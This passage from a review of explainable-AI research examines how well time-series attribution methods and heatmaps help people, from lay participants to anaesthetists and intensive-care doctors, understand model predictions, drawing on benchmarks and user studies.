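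Averages also hid differences between the predicted categories. Feature occlusion averaged 0.198 on a two-category dataset, but this fell to zero after Baer and colleagues subtracted half the difference between the categories' scores. This implies a score of about 0.4 for one category and almost nothing for the other. The researchers suspect that models associate certain replacement values with certain categories. For example, if a monitor has learned that a flat trace is normal, flattening the top-ranked readings would cancel an alarm but leave a prediction of "normal" unchanged, however accurate its attribution. Realistic replacements, such as those GRAIL generates for parts of a heartbeat, are one way to reduce the problem.

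### Planting a signal in artificial data

A localisation test needs no replacement values. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated series of 150 time steps of random noise and added one pattern to each at a random position. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a slope. The two categories of series differed only in the pattern's strength or in its length (30 or 60 steps).

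Researchers measure success by precision and recall. Suppose the pattern covers 30 steps and an attribution method highlights 40, of which 20 lie inside the pattern. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that lie inside the pattern, here 50%. Recall is the share of the pattern's steps that are highlighted, here 67%. The cut-off for counting a step as highlighted is arbitrary, so Baer and colleagues combined the results for every possible cut-off into one score, scaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect.

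They then ran a perturbation test on the same attributions. The two tests often differed on which category had the better attributions, and their results correlated only weakly.

One possible reason is that the model may not have used the pattern planted to distinguish the categories. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that high accuracy does not guarantee that a model relies on the intended signal. For instance, when the categories differ only in the pattern's length, a model could recognise the short pattern by the plain noise that follows it. An attribution that highlighted this noise would correctly show what the model used but score poorly on localisation. A poor localisation score can therefore come from a bad attribution method or from a model that used data outside the planted pattern.

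### The right moment, but every variable at once

Monitoring data usually contain many variables, so an attribution must identify both the moment and the variable. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, found that most methods could not reliably do both. They built 70 artificial datasets, typically with 50 variables over 50 time steps, and shifted the values inside a known block. Because they had generated the data, they could replace a reading with a new one from the same random process, which is about as neutral as a replacement can be.

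The networks in the reported results classified more than 95% of the series correctly. Even so, the attribution methods often picked the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every variable at those steps. On a patient's chart, oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure and glucose would all be red at four o'clock, although only one of them had mattered. An anaesthetist could check four variables in turn, but a plant operator with hundreds of sensors would have little indication of which ones to check.

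The kind of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. For the LSTM, a common recurrent network, altering the top-scored readings reduced accuracy no more clearly than altering random ones. A steep fall in accuracy also did not prove that a method had found the right readings, because in most cases the methods that caused the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall. This was an early sign of the disagreement that Baer and colleagues later measured.

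Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-step correction that works with any attribution method. It masks one whole time step and adds up how much all the attribution scores change. If the total passes a threshold, it does the same for each variable at that step separately. The final score for a reading is the product of the two totals, so a reading scores highly only if both its time step and its variable matter. This improved the results substantially but required recalculating the attributions many times.

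### Finding the broken component in a storage system

In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark by deliberately breaking parts of a real, working data-storage cluster. They disconnected disks, cut or slowed the servers' network links, and killed the software processes, called storage nodes, that manage the data. The benchmark contains 215 recordings, 83 of them without a fault, with 171 measurements taken every minute for 18 hours. Experts labelled the measurements that belonged to each broken component.

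They first compared 18 anomaly detectors and found no statistically significant difference among the best five. They then tested whether the scores from three of these could be used to locate the fault. Each score combines a contribution from every measurement, so ranking the contributions gives a simple attribution. The researchers graded the rankings with NDCG, which is higher when the faulty measurements appear near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order.

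| Fault | Faulty measurements (average) | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| One server's storage nodes | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Servers at different times | 94 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Storage nodes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

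The rankings were barely distinguishable from random ones. The 0.60 in the last row is close to the 0.57 that a random order scored, which was that high because well over half of the measurements were faulty. All three detectors scored zero when a single disk failed, which is when an engineer would most need help because they would have to find four measurements among 171.

This is strong evidence that a good detector is not necessarily a good diagnostic tool, but it is not evidence about SHAP or LIME, which Stanzione and colleagues did not test. The labels also cover only the component that the researchers broke, whereas a failed server disturbs measurements across the whole cluster. A detector that responded to those real disturbances would score lower, even if its ranking correctly showed what had triggered its alarm.

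Stanzione and colleagues also asked five general-purpose language models to interpret the recordings from a picture, a set of summary statistics or a written description. On average, the models named a faulty measurement in only 1% to 2% of cases. Telling them that a fault was present raised this rate by about 7 percentage points. Each model had a single attempt and no special training, so the result is a baseline, and more elaborate systems may do much better.

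### Finding the manipulated sensor in an industrial plant

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested SHAP and similar methods on anomaly alarms in industrial control systems (ICS). These systems run plants by reading sensors and sending commands to actuators such as pumps and valves. An attacker who falsifies a reading or command can make a tank overflow. A typical detector predicts the next value of every sensor and actuator and raises an alarm when the total error passes a threshold. The operator then has to find out which component the attacker manipulated.

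Fung and colleagues tested 156 manipulations, 67 from staged attacks on two real water systems in Singapore and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. When they ranked the components by prediction error at the moment of the alarm, the manipulated one came first in 8% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector, and in the top ten in 35% to 72%. Earlier research had suggested that finding the manipulated component was fairly easy. Researchers in one study correctly located eight of ten attacks by looking at the components with the largest prediction errors.

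More sophisticated attribution did not help at that moment. Fung and colleagues scored each method by dividing the manipulated component's rank by the number of components and averaging the results, so lower is better and a random order would score about 0.5. With a convolutional network as the detector, ranking by prediction error scored 0.187, SHAP scored 0.224, and LEMNA, a method designed for security software, scored 0.246.

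Much of the trouble came from the timing of the alarm. The neural networks took the latest 50 time steps as input. Most of those steps still showed normal operation if the alarm came early, and the rest of the plant had already reacted if it came late. In one attack on a water system, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down a purification stage. One detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, when many other components had already drifted from their expected values.

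When Fung and colleagues instead started the 50 steps exactly at the beginning of the attack, LEMNA's figure improved from 0.246 to 0.112. In a plant with 50 components, the manipulated one would move from about twelfth place to about sixth. LEMNA also did better than every other method they compared at this timing. An operator facing a live alarm doesn't know when the attack began, so these figures are more relevant to an investigator working from stored data. The figures were just as good for attacks that the detector had missed.

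A weighted average of several methods, calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, worked best for live use. Actuators with only a few settings, such as valves that are either open or closed, remained difficult. LEMNA's figure was 0.291 for these actuators and 0.085 for sensors, probably because the method treats the actuators' settings as continuous.

Later researchers have tried to account for the connections between components. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticises LIME, SHAP and LEMNA for scoring components individually, and proposes factorization machines, which model how pairs of inputs act together. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, restricts the detector to connections that physically exist in the plant, partly to make attribution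 easier. An experienced operator already knows many of these connections and could use them to rule out candidates on a ranked list, whereas a newcomer would have to accept the ranking.

### Accuracy and usefulness

How accurate a ranking must be depends on its users. Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems and asked them to rate hypothetical alarm displays from 1 to 5. A list of ten components that omitted the manipulated one in 5% of attacks received 4.29 on average, but the same list received 1.57 if it omitted that component in 40% of attacks. A display of all 34 components, which always includes the manipulated one, received only 2.43. With seven respondents and hypothetical displays, these ratings are only a rough guide to what operators want, and they do not show whether a list would speed up diagnosis.

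Perturbation and localisation tests evaluate only the attribution scores, so they cannot show whether anyone understands the display. Schlegel and Keim noted in 2021 that someone still has to communicate the scores after a test has identified a suitable attribution method. Even a correct heatmap can break up into stripes that readers cannot make sense of. The tests also cannot show whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more correct, a question Baer and colleagues asked in their 2026 experiment.

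## Experiments with people who have no domain knowledge

In 2026, Baer and colleagues measured how much a heatmap's accuracy matters to lay readers, using artificial curves that no one could have prior knowledge of. Other researchers have asked lay people whether an explanation helped them, or which of two explanations they preferred. Those questions are easier to ask, but the answers are poor evidence of what people have understood.

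### Predicting a simulated AI's decisions

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and about a third with a technical background. Each participant saw a series of curves with unlabelled axes and predicted whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. Every curve had 200 time steps and began as a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance. The researchers then added a 30-step pattern at a random position, either a peak, which made the curve class A, or a valley, which made it class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere, so the added one did not stand out.

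The researchers simulated an AI that always chose the class matching the pattern, so they knew the true reason for every decision and could set how accurate the heatmap was. For about a quarter of the participants, the coloured strip lay directly over the pattern. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the pattern. At 70%, the strip was about nine time steps out of place. The researchers also added some noise to every heatmap to make it look like the output of a real attribution method.

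Even a perfect heatmap was not enough to identify the class. It marked where the pattern was, which had nothing to do with the class, but not whether the pattern was a peak or a valley. Participants had to look at the shape of the curve under the strip and work out which shape belonged to which class. They practiced on 20 curves, seeing the AI's decision after each guess. They were then scored on how well they predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more curves without feedback.

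| Overlap of heatmap and pattern | Participants | Mean accuracy | Average correct out of 20 | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 13.8 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 10.9 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 10.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, or 10 curves out of 20. Participants with perfect heatmaps (100% overlap) clearly did better than those with 70% or 55% overlap. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit both no loss and a loss of almost three curves in 20. The researchers could rule out a loss of two or more curves between 70% and 55%.

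Baer and colleagues interpret these results as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further inaccuracy makes no difference. Part of the pattern is simpler to explain, because participants at 70% already scored little better than a coin toss and their accuracy had almost no room to fall. A steady decline that ended at chance level would look much the same. In either case, the researchers cannot tell whether a difference as large as that between the 100% and 85% heatmaps matters to readers, though they think real attribution methods could plausibly differ by that much.

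### Some people caught on and others guessed

The 51 participants who saw perfect heatmaps were split in a way the averages don't show. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Someone guessing would do that about once in 170 attempts, so these participants had almost certainly learned something. Many of the others stayed near chance. Less accurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who learned to predict the decisions, rather than making everyone slightly worse, and at 70% and 55% accuracy nobody got more than 15 right.

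The average of the group given perfect heatmaps was clearly above chance by the seventh practice curve. The averages of the other three groups never rose clearly above chance during practice.

The experiment cannot show why so many people failed with a perfect heatmap. Some may have mistaken the colour for the pattern itself, when it only marked where to look. Asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas". But only six of these 23 had seen perfect heatmaps, so this confusion accounts for few of the failures with perfect heatmaps.

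Successful participants often could not say what they had learned. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have known more than they could express, because an abstract shape is hard to put into words. Others may have learned to use the display without correctly understanding the AI's rule. That might be enough for someone who only has to anticipate an alarm, but not for a patient who has to tell a doctor what triggered it.

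Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment compares good heatmaps with worse ones. It cannot show how much a perfect heatmap helps compared with the curve alone, or whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The near-chance scores at 55% could mean that the heatmap contained too little usable information, or that it distracted some people from a pattern they would have found on their own.

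The test also required participants to both work out the rule and apply it. Someone who already knew that a peak meant class A could probably have coped with a 70% heatmap, which still covered about 21 of the pattern's 30 steps. If so, the misplaced strip mainly made the rule harder to discover, and readers with relevant knowledge might tolerate a less accurate heatmap. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment knew the rule in advance. Baer and colleagues propose studying domain expertise in later work and think it could either make up for an incorrect explanation or increase its effect.

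### Feeling that one understands

Participants also rated the explanations. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although only 45% had predicted 16 or more decisions correctly and only 27% could name the rule. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed that they understood, although nobody in that group had predicted 16 or more decisions correctly and two of the 48 people could name the rule.

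The ratings tracked accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect. In that group, the correlations between accuracy and the five ratings ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other groups, most were close to zero. This was almost unavoidable in the 70% and 55% groups, because their scores varied little more than they would have if everyone had guessed, and ratings can't reflect differences due to luck. The 85% group is stronger evidence, because its members differed more in accuracy and their ratings still mostly did not reflect it.

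Even with perfect heatmaps, the ratings contained little information about the participants who scored below 16, so a designer who relied on a questionnaire would have trouble finding the readers who most needed help.

Studies outside time series have found similar gaps. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from earlier research that people's impressions of an explanation can differ from its measured benefit and even contradict it. In a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people rated their understanding lower after a test that required them to use it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes that result and reports a new experiment showing that satisfaction can depend very little on what an explanation contains.

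In one experiment, 189 people in the United States chose the ages at which fictional couples and single people should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. During practice, a third of the participants received real reasons, for example that someone with a long lifespan should start later to get higher monthly payments. Another third received empty explanations, such as that starting at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest received no explanations. In a later test without help, participants who had seen real reasons were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 years for those who had seen none.

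The real reasons clearly worked better than the empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that supplied them. People who did well in the test reported that the explanations had helped them more, whichever kind they had received. A high rating may therefore come from someone who found the task easy. An empty explanation can serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, because it shows how much of a favourable rating comes from having any explanation at all.

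### The claim that LIME and SHAP greatly helped lay people

Saluja and colleagues had no such control in their 2021 study of sales forecasts. They concluded that LIME and SHAP "greatly helped" lay people understand a model's predictions. The model forecast how many deals a Helsinki consultancy would close each month, using records of its sales staff's meetings and contacts with clients.

The study had 60 participants, who were recruited around a university and mostly had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each judged ten forecasts. One group of 20 saw a chart of the five inputs that LIME scored highest, a second saw the same kind of chart from SHAP, and a third saw only the inputs and the forecast. After each forecast, participants answered a yes-or-no question about understanding it.

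| | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers out of 200 | 86 | 82 | 7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.60 | not applicable |
| Rating of the user experience (0 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.95 |

The gap between 7 and more than 80 is far too large to be chance, but the groups answered different questions. Participants with LIME or SHAP said whether the explanation had helped them understand the prediction, while those without an explanation said whether they could understand the prediction. For privacy, the researchers had rescaled all the inputs to run from 0 to 1, so a participant might see "0.31" for a month's meetings. People who see only a list of such numbers and a forecast have little basis for claiming to understand the forecast, whereas people who find a chart slightly informative can truthfully say that it helped.

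The answers are also hard to reconcile with "greatly". Participants said "no" in 114 out of 200 cases with LIME and in 118 with SHAP. They gave the explanations moderate ratings for satisfaction. The group without explanations rated the user experience highest, which Saluja and colleagues suggest is because that version of the study was simpler to use.

Participants reported whether the explanations helped them but did not have to show that they understood them. This matters because LIME and SHAP can give different accounts of the same forecast. For December 2018, LIME gave the most weight to the hours that sales staff had spent in meetings, which pushed the forecast strongly down. SHAP gave the most weight to the previous month's meetings about top clients, and all five of its leading inputs pushed the forecast up. The methods make different comparisons, so they can disagree without either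 being faulty. Across the ten forecasts, the LIME and SHAP groups reported being helped almost equally often.

The study therefore supports only the claim that, in about two cases out of five, educated people without knowledge of the business felt that an attribution chart had helped them. Whether they could have used the chart to predict the next forecast is unknown.

Saluja and colleagues had ruled out forward simulation for forecasts, but later researchers adapted it, including Brorsson and colleagues in their work with plant operators. In *XForecast* (2024), participants drew their own forecasts for 20 series, first without an explanation and then with one written in ordinary language. The researchers had already used automatic measures to sort the explanations into useful and not useful. The drawings became 5% more accurate with the useful explanations and 11% less accurate with the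 others. Researchers who asked only a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation helped could easily miss this loss of accuracy.

### What people prefer

The strongest evidence for giving lay readers examples instead of heatmaps also comes from people's opinions. For *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues paid 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare explanations of neural networks that classified images, short texts, spoken words and heart traces. Each question showed an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and the participant chose the better one. After removing careless participants, the researchers had 4,970 responses.

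For heart traces, people chose among explanation by example, SHAP and two other methods that highlight parts of the trace. The examples were the heartbeats in the training data that produced the most similar activity inside the network. People chose the examples in 84.8% of the responses where they were an option, and each highlighting method in between 32.8% and 42.0% of the responses where it was an option.

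People also preferred examples for images (89.6%) and spoken words (70.9%), but chose them in only 43.7% of cases for text. There they most often chose LIME (70.4%), which coloured individual words. A highlighted word such as "awful" already means something to a reader, which fits Schlegel and Keim's explanation of why heatmaps work less well on line plots.

Jeyakumar and colleagues say that their results show which explanations appeal to people without machine-learning knowledge, not which are superior. For heart traces, participants may not even have understood the data. To catch careless answers, the researchers asked participants whether they agreed with the network's predictions. The researchers did not expect the average person to be able to judge a heart trace, so in that part of the study they supplied the correct label and asked whether the network had got it right, which anyone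 could answer by comparing two labels. Participants also never faced the situation in which an explanation matters most, when the reader doesn't know whether to believe the prediction.

People can dislike an explanation because it is accurate. The highlighting methods sometimes marked flat sections of a heart trace and left out the spikes. Jeyakumar and colleagues suspect that people disliked seeing the network rely on features that a human would ignore. If the network did rely on the flat sections, that was the most important thing to know about it. Showing a few similar heartbeats with the same label would have looked reassuring and hidden the problem.

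Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, tested whether people learn from examples, not just which examples they prefer. They showed 103 students, mainly from science and engineering programmes, six examples of a model's stock-price forecasts next to the real prices. The students then had to pick out the same model's forecasts from three candidates, four times. INSIGHTS selects examples that are important and varied. Students who saw its selection were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw examples chosen by an older method. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but both groups did far better than the 33% expected from guessing.

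Examples can therefore teach people without special training how a model tends to behave. But the model in this test was very simple. It repeated the last price with some random noise, so students could recognise its forecasts without knowing the reason for each one. The students saw only examples and no heatmaps, so the study cannot show which works better. Examples may also be more useful to readers who know the field. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), participants used similar heartbeats to reason in clinical terms, such as the width of the main spike, which a lay reader would not know to look for.

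There is less evidence for counterfactuals, which Schlegel and Keim recommended for non-experts. In *ACTER* (2024), non-experts tried to find and correct the failures of AI agents that had learned by trial and error. They rated counterfactual explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable than the alternative, but did no better at the task with them. The agents chose actions rather than predicting from recorded data, so the result may not apply to time-series predictions. Schlegel and Seidl wrote in 2026 that most research on time-series explanations had concerned algorithms, and much less had concerned human factors.

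### Colours with a meaning that people have learned

Colour alone does not make a line plot too difficult for lay readers. *Pseudo-colouring an ECG enables lay people to detect QT-interval prolongation* (Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues, 2020) used colour to help people recognise a lengthened QT interval, a dangerous side effect of some medicines. The QT interval runs from the start of the heartbeat's main spike to the end of the T wave, and lengthening it can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The interval is hard to judge by eye because the safe limit depends on the heart rate.

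The researchers coloured the area under the trace according to a published medical rule that adjusts for heart rate. Purple, blue and green marked safe durations, while orange and red marked risky ones. The interval was normal if the T wave fell in the cool colours and too long if it fell in the warm ones.

Forty-three university students and staff with no knowledge of heart traces had 15 minutes of training and then judged 40 traces with and without the colours. On the standard layout, they caught 63% of prolonged intervals without colour and 83% with it. The share of normal traces they correctly called normal fell from 94% to 90% with colour. For participants to call an interval prolonged three times out of four, it had to exceed the limit by about 51 milliseconds without colour and 7 milliseconds with it.

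Participants in this experiment had been taught what the colours meant, whereas in Baer's experiment the colour only showed people where to look, and they had to work out what the shape meant. The colours here came from the same medical rule that decided which answers were correct, and did not explain a model's prediction. The display therefore nearly showed the answer, although participants still had to find the end of the T wave. The experiment is good evidence that lay people can read a coloured trace after brief training if an expert has already put the interpretation into the colours, which an attribution method cannot do by itself.

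*Can laypeople identify a drug-induced QT interval prolongation?* (2019), an earlier study by the same group, found that lay people could detect a clinically significant prolongation on a plain heart trace when they had a normal one to compare it with. This gives some support for showing lay readers a second series next to the first, although the study tested whether they could read the trace, not whether they understood a model.

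### Artificial tasks and real lay readers

The people in these experiments probably read graphs better than most people do. Baer et al. required participants to have a degree, Saluja et al. and Alahmadi et al. recruited around universities, and Eini Porat et al. excluded people who struggled with graphs. If fewer than half of a group of graduates could make good use of a perfect heatmap, the general public might well do worse.

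Real displays are also harder to read than the artificial ones. Baer's curves showed one variable with one decisive pattern, and the only important error in the heatmap was a shift along the time axis. Computer tests have found messier errors, such as high scores for almost every variable at the right moment. A lay reader looking at many coloured rows would have to choose between variables as well as find the right section of a line.

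An artificial task can also underestimate lay readers. The curves were deliberately abstract so that no outside knowledge would help, including the kind that lets a patient connect a dip in glucose with a missed lunch. The results apply best to people seeing unfamiliar data in an unfamiliar display, such as a patient's relative on the first day at a hospital bedside.

The simulated AI was also never wrong, so an accurate heatmap showed both what the AI relied on and what mattered for the task. A real model may rely on electrical noise, in which case an accurate heatmap would highlight the noise. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation reveals bad reasoning. None of the experiments on time-series explanations described here asked lay people to decide whether to believe a prediction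 that might be wrong, so they cannot show whether an attribution display would make someone at home more or less likely to act on a false alarm.

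## Experiments with clinicians who predict and treat from patient data

Unlike lay people reading unfamiliar curves, clinicians can check a prediction against their own assessment of the patient. In some experiments, clinicians forecast an event, such as a fall in blood oxygen, and researchers can check the forecast against the patient's record. In others, clinicians choose a treatment, but nobody knows the best choice, so researchers can measure only how much the advice changes the decision.

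### Prescience and five anaesthetists

Lundberg and colleagues (preprint 2017, journal article 2018) tested Prescience, their system for forecasting hypoxaemia during surgery, with five practising anaesthetists. The anaesthetists worked through recorded operations on a web page. In 198 tasks, they saw what was known before the operation and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia at any point during it. In another 523, the recording stopped partway through and they estimated the risk for the next five minutes. They gave each estimate as a multiple of the normal risk.

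Each anaesthetist used Prescience for about half of the tasks. Three used it for one half and two for the other, so nobody judged the same case twice.

The researchers scored the answers by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correctly predicted events against false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen case that led to hypoxaemia received a higher risk than a randomly chosen case that did not. Suppose two patients who became hypoxaemic received risks of 3.0 and 1.2, and two who did not received 1.5 and 0.8. Pairing each patient from the first group with each from the second gives four pairs, three of which are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

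| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation (198 tasks) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes (523 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

These figures come from the preprint. A University of Washington press release (2018) on the journal paper gives improvements of 16 and 12 per cent, which match the gains of 0.16 and 0.12 in the table.

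Both improvements were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). However, the researchers calculated this by resampling the cases, not the doctors. This suggests that the result would hold for other patients, but it is weak evidence about other anaesthetists because only five took part.

The cases were also unusual. In the real-time tasks that ended in hypoxaemia, the patient's oxygen had stayed at 95% or above for ten minutes and then fell to 92% or lower within five. In the comparison cases it stayed at 95% or above throughout. About a third of the real-time tasks ended in hypoxaemia, far more than an anaesthetist would expect in ordinary work. This rate affects what share of alarms are genuine. Suppose a doctor catches 60% of events and raises a false alarm in 20% of other cases. If a third of all cases are events, 60% of the alarms are genuine. If one case in a hundred is an event,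 only 3% are, even though the AUC is the same.

Lundberg and colleagues estimate that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemia events, they could anticipate 30% with Prescience, which would be about 2.4 million more events a year in the United States. They extrapolate from replayed recordings to live surgery, where the anaesthetist can see the patient and has other work to do, and they call for trials during live operations.

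### The risk figure and its explanation

Every anaesthetist who had help saw both the risk figure and the explanation. The model was more accurate than the doctors, so a doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the figure would have scored 0.83 before the operation and 0.81 during it. The whole improvement could therefore have come from the figure. The explanation may have added to the improvement by leading doctors to take the figure seriously, or reduced it by giving them reasons to dispute the figure. Telling these possibilities apart requires a third group that sees only the figure.

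The doctors with help did slightly worse than the model alone. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that anaesthetists who departed from the model's estimate were more likely to be wrong than right. The changes did make the ranking worse on average, but AUCs do not show how many individual changes were wrong. Some of the loss may also come from doctors using the scale inconsistently, for instance by writing 2 for one patient and 3 for another they considered equally at risk.

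One possible reason for the doctors' lower scores is how they weighted different measurements. To estimate those weights, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the anaesthetists' unassisted answers. Prescience depended heavily on the recent pattern of blood oxygen, while the anaesthetists seemed to give about as much weight to other measurements, such as exhaled carbon dioxide and peak ventilator pressure. *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning* (2017) provides further evidence that recent oxygen readings are useful for forecasting. Its model forecast about as well as anaesthetists from only 60 oxygen readings, one for each minute of the past hour. An explanation that showed doctors how much the oxygen trace matters could in principle teach them to forecast better without help, but the Prescience experiment did not test for learning.

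### Prescribing for sepsis with and without an explanation

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) included the comparison that the Prescience study lacked. The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis can cause low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Experts disagree about the best doses of both.

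The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of 17,083 patients. It divides each record into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 groups of similar patient states. For each group, it recommends the doses that, according to the records, should lead to the best survival.

Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients, the first four as practice. For the rest, the doctor saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses. The table shows the average difference from the doses chosen with the data alone.

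| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's dose changed what doctors prescribed, and adding the explanation made no appreciable difference. The figures count changes in either direction as positive, and doctors prescribe differently even without advice, so the figure of 90 ml per hour is not how far the AI moved each doctor's dose. The figure of 70 for other doctors' doses was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

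Doctors took an average of 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 seconds with the AI's suggested dose alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Either they absorbed the explanation quickly or many of them barely studied it. They also rated it poorly, at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors who rated it as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations with clinicians. Years of experience made almost no difference to how closely doctors followed the AI's advice.

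The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors' prescriptions, not how good those prescriptions were. If an explanation led doctors to accept good advice more often and reject bad advice more often, the two effects might cancel out in the average change in dose.

### Explanations of the wrong step

The explanation in that experiment listed five measurements, ranked by how close the patient's values were to the group average. An almost exactly average heart rate would rank near the top, even if it had no bearing on the dose. The list did not show why the AI recommended a particular dose, but a doctor would naturally read it as reasons for giving more or less fluid.

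Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. They were using their medical knowledge sensibly, but to work out why the list looked odd they needed machine-learning knowledge, because they had to understand how the model forms its groups. The result is therefore good evidence against this kind of explanation but weaker evidence against explanations of the dose itself.

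Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had a similar problem with SHAP. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records, trained a separate classifier to recognise each of the 750 groups, and used SHAP to explain the classifier. Their chart showed which measurements placed a patient in a group, but not why that group should receive a certain treatment.

One clinician had expected the recommendation to depend on central venous pressure, which doctors use to judge how full the circulation is. The chart instead highlighted blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, and the clinician had to guess at the reasoning. Another could not see why low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors, which the chart did not explain, and went against the AI.

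### Accepting part of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 24 intensive-care clinicians, most of them senior doctors, who thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients. For each of the two treatments, they chose whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. They had no AI for the first patient. For the second, they saw the AI's written recommendation, for the third, the recommendation with the SHAP chart, and for the fourth, the recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments. That chart ranked the treatments by the AI's score and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each.

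Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the text alone, and rated its boost to their confidence 1.08 points higher. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so part of this may reflect growing familiarity with the system. But they chose exactly what the AI recommended about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. Clinicians who had not seen the recommendation matched it 33% of the time.

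Participants matched the senior doctors' usual choice 50% of the time when they saw the AI's output and 63% of the time when they didn't. In the 36 decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, participants fully matched the AI in only six. The AI may have made them less likely to choose the usual treatment without leading them to choose the one it recommended, but these differences were not statistically significant.

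Sivaraman and colleagues use the recordings to explain this pattern. Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision. Three sometimes left the whole decision to the AI, mostly when they were unsure, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. The remaining twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the fluid but refuse the vasopressor, agree with the treatment but not the dose, or start with fluid and hold off on the vasopressor for a few hours. The AI had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions made with it.

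Negotiation looks like the critical use of advice that designers hope for, and the clinicians who negotiated rated the AI more useful than the others did. Its effect on patients is unknown. The model estimates the value of a combination of doses, so a doctor who adopts only half of the combination gives a treatment that the model did not recommend. The researchers also chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with most past clinicians, so the 42% is a poor estimate of how often clinicians would agree with the AI in everyday practice.

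The displays also made decisions feel harder. Participants rated cases 1.08 points more difficult with the chart of alternatives than without any AI. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence gave participants more to consider, particularly when it conflicted with their own view. More thought could help with a stable patient but be a drawback in an emergency.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

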